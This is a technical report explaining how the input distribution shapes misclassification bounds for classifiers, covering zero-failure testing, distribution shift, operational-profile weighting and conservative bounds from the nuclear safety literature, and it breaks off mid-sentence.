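# How the choice of input distribution changes a classifier's misclassification bound

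## What does a misclassification bound say, and about which inputs?

A classifier is a program that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For example, an image classifier might label a picture "pedestrian" or "cyclist". A misclassification bound is an upper limit on the probability that the classifier returns the wrong label. Safety engineers want such a limit before they use a classifier in a car's braking system.

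No tester can try every possible picture or file, so a misclassification bound has to refer to inputs that arrive in certain proportions, such as a particular mix of daytime and nighttime street scenes. A probability distribution describes those proportions. If they change, the classifier's misclassification probability can change too, even though it still gets the same inputs wrong.

### The error set and its weight

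Suppose that every input $x$ has one correct label $f(x)$, and write $h(x)$ for the label that the classifier returns. The inputs on which the two disagree form the error set $E$. No probability has come in yet, since $E$ depends only on the classifier and on what counts as correct. Now take a distribution $P$ over inputs. The misclassification probability $R_P$ is the weight that $P$ puts on $E$:

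$$R_P = P(E) = \int 1_E(x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

Here $p$ is the density of $P$, and $1_E(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is in $E$ and 0 otherwise. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula to measure reliability. It takes $p$ to be an estimate of how often each kind of input occurs in use, which reliability engineers call the operational profile.

A classifier can have a large error set and a tiny $R_P$ if $P$ very rarely produces inputs from that set. Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, accept that a network that lacks robustness only on very unlikely inputs might reasonably count as robust. They also note that analysts usually don't know the input distribution and approximate it from whatever data they have.

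(Some inputs have no single correct label. A blurred shape may be a dog or a fox, and annotators disagree. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) handles this by letting the label be random given the input, with the fixed label as a special case. $P$ then has to describe inputs and labels together, and $R_P$ becomes the probability that $h(X)$ differs from the label $Y$. The simpler picture is enough for most of what follows.)

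The reference distribution $P$ is the one used to test the classifier or compute the bound. The deployment distribution $Q$ is the distribution of inputs the classifier receives in use. Someone who relies on the classifier cares about $R_Q$, but the evidence nearly always concerns $R_P$.

### Four claims behind one number

A developer who writes "error below 0.1%" could mean at least four different things.

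The most modest claim is an error rate on a test set, which is the number of errors divided by the number of tests. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses a made-up log of 50,000 decisions by a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Four of the decisions are wrong, so the error rate is 0.00008. If the labels are right, that figure is certain, because it describes only the decisions in the log.

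A confidence bound extends the result from the tests to the distribution that produced them. It is an upper limit on $R_P$, computed from a sample by a method that gives a correct limit with a stated frequency, such as 95%. For the same four errors in 50,000 decisions, the standard binomial calculation gives a 95% bound of about 0.00018, more than double the observed rate.

In its *New Report* of February 2026, NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on a fixed list of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance over the wider population of similar questions, and warns that common practice conflates them. Estimates of generalized accuracy need wider error bars because they must also account for chance in which questions were chosen. Zhao and colleagues note that using test accuracy to estimate reliability assumes that the test set represents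 the operational profile. They doubt that this holds for much existing data, since developers tend to balance it across categories so that the model does well on each one.

A verified bound is proved rather than estimated from a sample. The analyst assumes an input distribution, such as a certain kind of random noise around a given image, and uses the network's weights to derive an upper limit on the misclassification probability. The bound has no sampling error, but it is proved only for the assumed distribution, and the proof doesn't show whether real inputs follow that distribution.

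A method called "verification" can give a guarantee similar to what this report calls a confidence bound. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) contrast older verification, which checks whether a property holds on all inputs, with their own, which concerns how often it holds under a distribution $D$ that the analyst picks. Their tool, PROVERO, runs the network on random samples and guarantees that its answer is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$, within a chosen error margin.

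Worst-case risk, finally, gives up on a single distribution. The analyst names an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, the set of distributions that the guarantee is meant to cover, and takes the highest misclassification probability in it:

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} R_Q$$

Suppose an image classifier errs on 0.1% of daytime pictures and 2% of night pictures, and $\mathcal{U}$ contains every mixture of the two with at most 30% night pictures. The worst mixture has exactly 30%, so the worst-case risk is $0.7 \times 0.001 + 0.3 \times 0.02 = 0.0067$. This bound is stronger than a bound for one mixture, but it no longer holds when the share of night pictures exceeds 30%, as it does in Norway in December.

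### The bound from a clean run of tests

The simplest confidence bound applies when the classifier makes no errors in testing. This case needs its own formula because the usual normal approximation can fail when events are rare or absent, a point for which *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites the medical literature. With no errors, the usual estimate of the standard error is zero, so the confidence interval has zero width.

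Draw $N$ inputs independently from $P$. If the true misclassification probability is $r$, each test comes out clean with probability $1-r$, and all $N$ do so with probability $(1-r)^N$. The larger $r$ is, the harder a clean run is to explain as luck. The 95% bound $q$ is the value at which that luck has shrunk to one chance in twenty:

$$(1-q)^N = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $N \ln(1-q) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$. For small $q$, $\ln(1-q)$ is close to $-q$, so $q \approx 3/N$. With 3,000 clean tests, the exact solution is 0.000998, or about 0.001.

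This is the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand proposed for medicine in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, introduced it to surgeons, who were then publishing series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a major vascular injury. The highest true rate compatible with those records ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. The approximation is close even in small samples. With 20 patients it gives 15%, and the exact figure is 14%.

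Run backwards, the formula gives the size of test that a target requires. For confidence $c$ and a misclassification probability of at most $q$,

$$N = \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, use this bound to plan tests of software that estimates customers' ages at self-service tills. At 95% confidence, they need about 60 error-free tests to limit the misclassification rate to 5%, 600 for 0.5% and 1,500 for 0.2%. The number of tests is inversely proportional to the limit, so a limit of one in a million takes about three million error-free tests. A single error in $N$ tests raises the bound from roughly $3/N$ to $4.7/N$.

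The 95% confidence level describes the testing procedure. If $R_P$ is above $q$, the chance of seeing no misclassifications in a run this long is less than 5%. This does not imply a 95% chance that $R_P$ is below $q$ for this particular classifier. That conclusion also requires a prior assumption about how low $R_P$ was likely to be.

### Where the distribution enters

The derivation uses $P$ only once, in assuming that each test is an independent draw from $P$. That is why each test has the same chance $r$ of failing, even though any given picture is either in $E$ or not. (The classifier must also stay fixed, so the formula no longer applies if a developer retunes it after a failure and then repeats the same tests.) You can't tell from the 3,000 clean results which distribution the tests were drawn from. If they were drawn from a different one, the same arithmetic would bound the chance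 of failure under that distribution instead.

In their simulated example of an age test, Ivrissimtzis and colleagues take equal numbers of people from each year of age from 12 to 17. They leave out small children because the software would almost certainly classify them correctly, which would inflate the score. For a fixed age threshold, a clean run therefore bounds the average error over these six ages, weighted equally. A shop where most under-age customers are 17 has a different distribution and very probably a higher error rate, since a 17-year-old is easier to mistake for an adult. The choice of ages is sensible, but the 0.5% applies only to that choice of $P$. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues are careful to call the formula an empirical rule of thumb.

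Independence can fail just as easily. In the car log, Salako and Muhammad count only decisions from one narrow slice of driving, such as driving with one software version through urban junctions with traffic lights, in dry daytime conditions, at 10 to 15 metres per second. Even within a slice, successive decisions resemble each other. Their sample excerpt shows six consecutive decisions from a single traffic situation, as the gap to the object ahead shrinks from 24.6 to 20.9 metres. They say that the assumption of independent draws from a stable profile is approximate at best.

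### Two kinds of doubt

A bound of 0.001 from 3,000 tests with no misclassifications can mislead for two unrelated reasons. The sample may have been lucky, or $P$ may be the wrong input distribution, and running more tests from $P$ helps only with the first problem.

In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, Manski (1992) separates statistical problems, which come from having a finite sample, from identification problems, which would remain even if the sample were unlimited. He writes that larger samples sharpen the inferences researchers already make but do not allow new kinds. For a classifier, unlimited tests on inputs drawn from $P$ would determine $R_P$ exactly but would not determine $R_Q$.

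Suppose a malware classifier fails on every file produced by one obscure packer (a tool that compresses and scrambles program code) and classifies all other files correctly. These files make up one in 100,000 of the vendor's collection and one in 200 of the files a certain customer receives, so $R_P = 0.00001$ and $R_Q = 0.005$. The vendor runs 3,000 tests, finds no errors, as happens with a probability of 97%, and reports a bound of 0.001. The customer's error rate is five times that. If the vendor then runs three million tests, it finds about 30 errors, and the bound falls to roughly 0.000014. This bounds $R_P$ more tightly, but the customer's error rate is now more than 300 times the bound.

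The extra tests provided information about $E$, because an attentive analyst who saw thirty errors from the same packer would find the fault. But the analyst can't tell from these tests how many such files the customer gets.

The same distinction applies to evaluations of language models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses tests in which people try to provoke a model into harmful output, and lists statistical sufficiency and distributional validity as separate requirements. Even with hundreds of prompts, sampling uncertainty can be large. Getting no harmful answers to 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely if the true harm rate is 0.001 as it is if the rate is 0.0005, so the result barely helps distinguish the two rates. Kaur also points out that a harm rate depends on the sampling protocol and the scoring rule as well as the model. Reynolds (2026),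 in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, makes a similar point about benchmarks. A high score may reflect general legal reasoning or only skill at questions that come with their source text, and adding more questions of the same kind may never show which.

### Names for the ways inputs change

The density ratio measures the gap between $P$ and $Q$ at a single input: how many times likelier that input is under $Q$ than under $P$,

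$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

where $q(x)$ is the density of $Q$ (and has nothing to do with the bound $q$ above). For the packed files in the example it is 500. Where $P$ puts no weight at all and $Q$ puts some, the ratio is infinite, and tests from $P$ are no evidence about those inputs unless one adds an assumption that connects them to the inputs that were tested. Manski notes that when such an assumption is wrong in the region without data, the data cannot expose it. This need not mean that the classifier fails there. Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Beyond Discrepancy*, observe that many large models do well on inputs far from their training data, and that analyses by density ratio are often too pessimistic for that reason. Their own guarantees rest on an assumption about features that both distributions share.

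There are standard names for three patterns of change:

- Covariate shift: the inputs change in frequency, while the correct label for each input stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night.
- Label shift: the classes change in frequency, while the inputs within each class keep their distribution. During an outbreak the share of malicious files might rise from 1% to 20%, with each kind of file looking as it did before.
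- Concept shift: the correct label for the same input changes. A security company decides that a certain advertising toolbar now counts as malicious, and yesterday's right answer is today's error.

Terminology varies between papers. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls label shift "prior probability shift", and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines label shift as a change in the labels while the input distribution stays the same, which is close to what most others call concept shift. It therefore helps to check how each paper defines "label shift" before comparing guarantees against it.

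Under label shift, the density ratio takes a single value for each class, which is the ratio of class shares that Lecestre (2025) sets out to estimate in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*. In the outbreak, it is 20 for malicious files and about 0.8 for harmless ones. If every input has one fixed correct label, label shift is a special case of covariate shift, because changing the class shares cannot change what any particular file is. Label shift differs from covariate shift only when some inputs are ambiguous. For example, a suspicious-looking file is more likely to be malicious during an outbreak than before it.

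With fixed labels, covariate shift and label shift both leave the error set $E$ unchanged but change the probability of the inputs in it. Concept shift changes the labels, so $E$ can grow even when every input is exactly as frequent as before, with a density ratio of 1 throughout. Detecting this requires checking the labels again, because statistics on the inputs alone will not reveal it.

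## How does the distribution decide how much each error counts?

An analyst can calculate how a change of distribution affects the misclassification probability by dividing the inputs into regions and measuring how often the classifier errs in each region and how often inputs fall there.

### A weighted sum

Choose regions $c_1, \dots, c_m$ that do not overlap and together cover all inputs. Write $p_i$ for the probability that an input drawn from $P$ falls in region $c_i$, and $\lambda_i$ for the probability that the classifier mislabels an input from that region. Every misclassified input lies in exactly one region, so the contributions add up:

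$$R_P = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \lambda_i$$

Suppose that an image classifier errs on 0.1% of clear daytime pictures, 2% of clear night pictures and 30% of pictures taken in heavy snow. Four sets of weights give four different answers:

| Day / night / snow | Contributions (percentage points) | Misclassification probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90% / 9% / 1% | 0.09 + 0.18 + 0.30 | 0.57% |
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 0.06 + 0.60 + 3.00 | 3.66% |
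| One third each | 0.03 + 0.67 + 10.00 | 10.7% |
| 0% / 0% / 100% | 0 + 0 + 30 | 30% |

The classifier is the same in every row. In the top row, snow accounts for 1% of the pictures and more than half of the errors. Replacing one clear-daylight picture in a hundred with a snow picture raises the misclassification probability from 0.57% to 0.87%, while replacing it with a clear-night picture raises it by only 0.02 percentage points. The bottom row is the worst possible mixture, because a weighted average of error rates cannot exceed the largest of them.

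Giving the three conditions equal weight means assuming that a third of all pictures show heavy snow. A tester who collects the same number of pictures for each condition and reports the overall error rate makes this assumption, probably without meaning to.

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows how the choice of distribution can lead to a dispute. A customer asks two testers to check a promise that a classifier labels 90% of dog and cat pictures correctly. The classifier gets 95% of cats and 85% of dogs right. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. The other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. With Germany's ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%.

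Both testers could have reached that figure by weighting their results for each animal by its real share, but their estimates would have been less precise. The tester with only 100 dogs would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 pictures in the right proportions. The true value is so close to the promised 90% that neither estimate could reliably show whether the classifier reaches it.

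The weights only matter as far as the regions' error rates differ. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, ran language models on two reading tests, one with yes-or-no questions and one with multiple-choice questions at high-school level. GPT-4o got 90.9% of the yes-or-no questions right but only 55.2% of the multiple-choice ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%. If the share of multiple-choice questions rises from 10% to 90%, the weighted sum takes GPT-4o's error rate from 12.7% to 41.2%, and Sonnet 4.5's only from 10.6% to 15.4%. At the 10% end the two models look much alike. (The researchers assumed these mixes for illustration and did not measure anyone's use.)

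Faults in ordinary software, like a classifier's errors, have to be weighted by how often they occur, so the number of faults alone does not determine the failure rate. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

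### How finely to cut

The weighted sum is exact for any division into regions. But $\lambda_i$ also depends on $P$, because it is the error rate when inputs within the region are distributed according to $P$. Applying the 30% error rate for snow to a new mixture therefore assumes that the snow pictures are of the same sort as before. The 30% doesn't carry over from a town that mostly gets flurries to one that gets blizzards.

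Smaller regions reduce this problem. Wiesbrock proposes dividing regions until all samples from a region are likely to have the same failure rate, so that how inputs are distributed within it no longer matters. He concedes that testers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources, and recommends dividing as finely as they can.

Dividing the inputs into smaller regions reveals differences in difficulty that large regions hide, but small regions contain too little data to estimate their weights. If every region shrinks to a single input, each $\lambda_i$ becomes 0 or 1, and the tester needs the probability of every individual picture.

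Zhao handles the difficulty with two distributions. The operational profile gives the frequency of each task, and the other distribution gives the frequency of the different forms in which users present it within each task, such as slightly different images of the same object or different wordings of the same question. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues, who changed the formatting of prompts but not their meaning and saw one language model's accuracy vary by up to 76 percentage points. He points out that this range does not measure how often formatting causes failures in practice, which also depends on which formats people use.

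### From data to weights

Zhao and colleagues had already turned the weighted sum into a full procedure for classifiers in 2021. Their running example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility. A classifier learns to assign one of two labels to points in a unit square, and the assessor must give an upper bound on the probability that the classifier mislabels the next random point. The points could stand for red and green traffic lights.

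The procedure first divides the square into cells small enough to have one correct label each. This relies on an earlier finding that, in image datasets, images with different correct labels are always some minimum distance apart. Zhao and colleagues estimated a cell size limit of 0.004013 from the distances between differently labelled points. They chose cells 0.004 wide, which gives 62,500 cells (250 × 250).

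Next comes the probability of each cell. With 62,500 cells, simply counting the data points in each would leave many cells at zero, so they used kernel density estimation. This method places a small bump on every data point and adds the bumps up to a smooth surface, which is high where data are dense. For data points $X_1, \dots, X_n$ in one dimension, the estimated density is

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{nh}\sum_{j=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x-X_j}{h}\right)$$

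where $K$ is the shape of the bump, here a bell curve, and the bandwidth $h$ sets its width. If $h$ is too small, every data point becomes a separate spike. If it is too large, real differences blur. Multiplying the density at a cell's centre by the cell's area, 0.000016, gives the estimate of $p_i$. To see how uncertain the density is, the assessor draws new datasets at random from the original one, with repetition, and repeats the estimate on each. None of this needs labels, so raw records of use are enough.

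Zhao and colleagues chose a bandwidth of 0.2, which did best in cross-validation (fitting on part of the data and checking on the rest). This is fifty times the width of a cell, so neighbouring cells get almost the same weight, and the 62,500 weights contain far less information than 62,500 independent values would. The smoothing would also erase any patch of heavy use much narrower than a fifth of the square's width.

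The assessor then estimates the error rate $\lambda_i$ in each cell by drawing random points from it and counting how many the classifier mislabels. The correct label comes from the labelled data in the cell. If those data have different labels, the procedure cautiously sets the cell's error rate to 1. If the cell is empty, the procedure uses the label the classifier most often gives to random points in the cell.

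I think that last rule is the weakest part of the procedure, because a classifier that is wrong throughout an empty cell is assigned zero error there.

With two labels, the estimated error rate of an empty cell can never exceed one half. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a strong assumption if the classifier does worse than chance in some regions, and they suggest paying people to label inputs in those regions.

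Finally the assessor combines the cells. The estimate of $R_P$ is the sum of the estimated weights times the estimated error rates. If all these quantities are independent, its variance is

$$\mathbb{V}[R_P] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left( \mathbb{E}[\lambda_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[p_i] + \mathbb{E}[p_i]^2\,\mathbb{V}[\lambda_i] + \mathbb{V}[\lambda_i]\,\mathbb{V}[p_i] \right)$$

and the upper bound with 97.5% confidence is the estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations.

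The weights are not independent, since they must sum to 1 and neighbouring cells share the same bumps. If the density estimate is too low at one point near the boundary between the two labels, it is probably also too low in the surrounding cells, which are the ones with the errors. Ignoring these correlations can make the bound much too tight. Zhao and colleagues admit that independence is hard to justify, but keep the assumption because it makes the mathematics tractable.

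The result depends on two other assumptions about the input distribution. The data must represent future use, because the density estimate copies the data's proportions, including any artificial balance between classes. Inputs within each cell must also be uniformly distributed. Zhao and colleagues expect this to be common in tiny cells, where inputs differ only by noise, but say that a safety case would have to justify the assumption.

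### What the estimates came to

Zhao and colleagues applied the procedure to the running example, two more artificial datasets of points in a square, and two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

| Dataset | Cells | Unweighted cell average | Weighted estimate | 97.5% bound | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 62,500 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 | 0.0180 |
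| Sparse points | 62,500 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0800 |
| Dense points | 250,000 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 | 0.0053 | 0.0079 |
| MNIST | likeliest 170,000 | 0.107 | 0.037 | none | 0.0235 |
| CIFAR-10 | likeliest 23,000 | 0.238 | 0.234 | none | 0.0853 |

The difference between the unweighted average $\bar\lambda$ and the weighted estimate comes from the profile alone:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i\lambda_i - \bar\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(p_i - \tfrac{1}{m}\right)\lambda_i$$

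Errors in cells with above-average probability count more in the weighted estimate than in the unweighted one, and errors in less likely cells count less. In the running example, the boundary between the two labels runs near the middle of the square, where most errors occur and the data are densest, so the weighted estimate is about 1.6 times the unweighted one. The sparse dataset has a nearly flat profile, so weighting changes little. On MNIST, the weighted estimate is only about a third of the unweighted average, which suggests that the classifier does better on the more likely cells.

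The gap between the weighted estimate and the test error is harder to explain. If the test points follow $P$, the test error estimates the same $R_P$ as the weighted sum. Yet the test error is nearly four times the weighted estimate in the running example and nearly ten times on the sparse dataset. Both test errors lie far above the supposed 97.5% bounds. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low cell averages to the robustness of these classifiers, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change the label. But the self-labelled empty cells could produce the same pattern. The gap is largest on the sparse dataset, which probably has the most empty cells, and shrinks to a factor of 1.5 on the dense one.

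The bounds are suspiciously close to the estimates. For the running example, the results table gives a variance of 0.000004 and a bound of 0.004899, just above the estimate of 0.004891. That bound only follows if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the bound should be about 0.0088, which is still below the test error.

By contrast, the weighted estimate for CIFAR-10 images (0.234) is 2.7 times the test error (0.0853) because the procedure also tests many slightly altered versions of each image, which the classifier often gets wrong. The procedure treats all small pixel changes as equally likely, but a real camera produces some kinds of noise much more often than others. The two figures are therefore best read as misclassification probabilities under two different distributions, neither of which necessarily matches the distribution of images the classifier encounters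 in use.

The image results also cover only part of the input space. Zhao and colleagues first compressed the images with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to represent an image with a few numbers. This reduced MNIST from 784 pixel values to 8 dimensions and CIFAR-10 from 3,072 to 16. Cutting each axis into 250 gives 62,500 cells in two dimensions, but about $1.5 \times 10^{19}$ in eight. They estimated the density in the compressed space and tested only the most likely cells. At 6.74 seconds per cell, testing the 23,000 cells for CIFAR-10 still takes about 43 hours of computing. They calculated no variance for the image datasets, so the estimates of 0.037 and 0.234 have no confidence bound.

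For the untested cells, they suggest assuming an error rate of 1 or using an average from the tested cells. The first option is cautious, but it adds a full percentage point to the estimate if the tested cells hold 99% of the probability. Using an average assumes that rare inputs are no harder than common ones, which looks optimistic for MNIST, where error rates already seem higher in the rarer tested cells.

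### Sampling cells instead of ranking them

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the procedure to give image classifiers a confidence bound too. They still estimate the density in an autoencoder's compressed space. But instead of the likeliest cells, they pick $k$ small neighbourhoods at random, each centred on an image reconstructed from the collected data, and weight them by estimated density:

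$$\hat R = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \hat\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i}$$

The variance of the $\hat\lambda_i$ is used to calculate an upper bound. This bound accounts only for the randomness in which neighbourhoods were sampled. Dong and colleagues assume that errors in the density and in the individual $\hat\lambda_i$ are negligible by comparison, which is a strong assumption for a density estimated in 8 or 16 dimensions.

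The weighting also looks questionable. Random sampling already picks common kinds of input more often, and multiplying by the density counts their frequency again, so an input ten times as common as another has a hundred times the influence. If the images follow $P$, as the method assumes, the plain average over the sampled neighbourhoods should be closer to $R_P$. Dong and colleagues also calculate that average, but only for comparison, as the value for a flat profile.

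Dong and colleagues tested classifiers after adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images to make a network more robust. On CIFAR-10, this nearly doubled the test error, from 0.0854 to 0.1628, but lowered the estimated misclassification probability. Which classifier is better therefore depends on whether the distribution contains only clean images or also includes altered versions of them. On a small ground robot that recognises traffic signs, however, adversarial training cut average precision (a standard score for object detection) from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make the system less reliable overall.

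If the collected data do not represent actual use, the assessor can build a separate "operational dataset" from records of similar products, simulations and expert reweighting, and estimate the input density from it. If the system is already running, the assessor can update the estimate with the inputs it receives and use a detector for sudden changes.

### When the weights are uncertain

A coarser division avoids density estimation altogether, because the assessor can count how often each region appears in a log of use. The counts are still uncertain, especially for rare regions. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, replace each weight with an interval. If $m_k$ of the $M$ inputs in the log fall in region $k$, the expected weight lies between

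$$\frac{m_k}{M+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m_k+s}{M+s}$$

where $s$ sets how much influence prior beliefs have. In effect, the assessor adds $s$ imaginary inputs to the log and lets them fall wherever they do the most good or the most harm.

Suppose the classifier that errs on 30% of snow pictures is used where a log of 100 pictures has 90 by day, 9 at night and 1 in snow. With $s = 2$, the misclassification probability ranges from 0.56%, if the two imaginary pictures show daylight, to 1.15%, if they show snow. With 10,000 pictures in the same proportions, the range shrinks to between 0.570% and 0.576%. These ranges reflect only the choice of prior beliefs, not the chance that the log was unusual. At 95% confidence, one snow picture in 100 is compatible with a true snow share of up to 4.7%, which would put the misclassification probability at about 1.7%.

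In their case study, Tunctürk and colleagues had three language models read chemical safety pages and vote on which hazard statements applied. Instead of using the log formula, they declared a profile of 20% substances with one hazard statement and 80% with several. Letting the 20% vary between 5% and 35% increased the width of the interval for the system's failure probability from 0.026 to 0.038. Most of that width came from limited evidence about the models, so further testing would have helped more than better usage data. This may not hold for a classifier whose error rates differ as much as 0.1% and 30%.

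*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the choice of test scenarios, treating the target distribution as uncertain when judging whether the scenarios represent it. Where there are no logs, experts can estimate frequencies. Wiesbrock asks them only for simple frequencies, such as how often it rains, and rules for how conditions depend on each other, then uses these to compute the probability of every combination of conditions.

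A description of permitted operating conditions is not enough to supply the weights. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, also place a bump on each recorded data point, but use the bumps to draw the border of the region where a system may operate. They first merge near-identical records, and the number of visits to a condition has no effect on the border. An aircraft that met a certain crosswind once would get the same region as one that met it a thousand times. Kernel density estimation would place a separate bump for each of the thousand visits.

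Even a long log can be misleading. Zhao notes that important groups of tasks may be sparse in deployment records, that privacy rules limit what operators can keep, and that users report only some failures. Salako and Muhammad show that if a log doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers when recording failures, even trying to use it cautiously can produce overoptimistic claims. As a check, Zhao proposes dating each profile, using it to predict failures in later operation, and comparing the prediction with what happens.

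## What happens to a tested bound when use differs from the tests?

Suppose a classifier passed all its tests, but customers use it on a different mix of inputs. The old results are still somewhat useful, because the classifier still labels each tested night picture correctly, however common night pictures have become. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) calculated the bound that such tests still support. They wrote about software that shuts down nuclear reactors, where the usual formula assumes that the tests match real use.

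### The assumption in the safety standard

That formula appears in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. It concerns "demands", events that require the system to act, such as a pump failure. IEC (2000) attaches five conditions to the formula in an annex to part 7 of the standard. The test inputs must have the same distribution as the demands in operation, and the test runs must be statistically independent. The tester also needs an adequate way to detect failures and more than 100 test cases, none of which may fail.

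Bishop and Povyakalo list the same five conditions from the second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010 and still current. Voting on part 7 of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC says the new version of that part revises this annex. According to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, the third edition is due in early 2027.

Elsewhere in the annex, one formula requires inputs spread uniformly over the input space, and another requires equal chances for each property of the program. Jones (2022), in the mailing-list post *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, compared these conditions and wondered whether the uniform one was meant to keep costs down. A likelier reason is that the formula is for measuring how precisely the tests check a shutdown threshold. For two measured variables and an accuracy of 1%, the annex gives a figure of 10,000 tests, but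 this result doesn't provide a failure probability for actual use.

The best-known application is the computerised protection system at Sizewell B, an English nuclear power station. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) report in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* that engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands on the final version of the system. This supported a failure probability of at most 0.001 per demand with 99% confidence. The zero-failure formula gives a bound of 4.6/5,000, or 0.00092.

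May, Hughes and Lunn (1995), in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software*, explain what the first condition means in practice. A plant model has to produce inputs that the real plant could have produced, and with the right frequencies, so they randomised an existing non-random plant model.

Testing with the wrong input frequencies can make the bound several times too low. Suppose one type of fault caused 0.1% of 5,000 simulated demands, or five tests, but causes 1% of real demands. The 99% bound is then about 0.006 instead of 0.001. British nuclear operators don't rely on the bound alone. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the guide that the UK nuclear regulator ONR publishes for its inspectors, highly recommends statistical testing, but with deterministic methods as the primary basis of the case for the software. It treats 0.0001 failures per demand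 as the lowest rate anyone can justify claiming for a single computer-based safety system.

### From clean tests to a new bound

Divide the inputs into $m$ classes that do not overlap. The tester has run $n_i$ tests in class $i$, $N$ in all, and the classifier made no errors. In this section, $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$ in use, under the deployment distribution $Q$. The unknown error rate in the class is $\lambda_i$, as before. The probability of a clean run is

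$$\prod_{i=1}^{m} (1-\lambda_i)^{n_i}$$

Bishop and Povyakalo extend the zero-failure argument from a single error rate to a list of rates, one for each class. At confidence $1-\alpha$, they keep every list for which the probability of a test run with no failures is at least $\alpha$, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. They then look for the list with the highest misclassification probability in use, the weighted sum $R_Q = \sum_i p_i\lambda_i$.

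A computer can solve this for any particular set of numbers, but the exact problem has $2^m-1$ candidate solutions, or 1,023 for ten classes, and no simple formula covers them all. Bishop and Povyakalo therefore replace $1-\lambda_i$ with $e^{-\lambda_i}$, which is never smaller. Every list that they kept before still qualifies, along with a few more, so the new bound can only be too high. Taking logarithms turns the condition into a plain sum:

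$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} n_i\lambda_i \le \ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The right-hand side is 3.0 for 95% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. It works like a budget. Raising the error rate in class $i$ by one percentage point uses up $0.01\,n_i$ of the budget and adds $0.01\,p_i$ to the misclassification probability. The worst case spends everything in the class with the highest ratio of $p_i$ to $n_i$ and leaves the other error rates at zero. This gives the bound

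$$R_Q \le \max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The class with the fewest tests relative to its use sets the bound. This can be a class with 1,000 tests if most inputs in use come from it. A class with six tests doesn't loosen the bound if it is just as rare in use as in the tests.

An error rate can't exceed 1, so a class with fewer than three tests at 95% confidence, or fewer than five at 99%, can't use up the whole budget. The rest goes to the class with the next highest ratio. A class with no tests uses none of the budget, but the analyst has to assume that the classifier gets every input in it wrong, so the class adds its full share of use to the bound.

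Now write $t_i = n_i/N$ for the share of the tests that fell in class $i$. The bound becomes

$$R_Q \le S\,\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{N}, \qquad S = \max_i \frac{p_i}{t_i}$$

When use differs from the tests, the ordinary zero-failure bound is multiplied by $S$, the largest ratio of a class's probability in use to its share of the tests. Each ratio is the density ratio from the first section, calculated for a whole class. If use matches the tests, every ratio is 1 and the bound doesn't change.

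The factor $S$ also applies to a classifier that made some errors in testing. If $P$ is the distribution with class shares $t_i$, then

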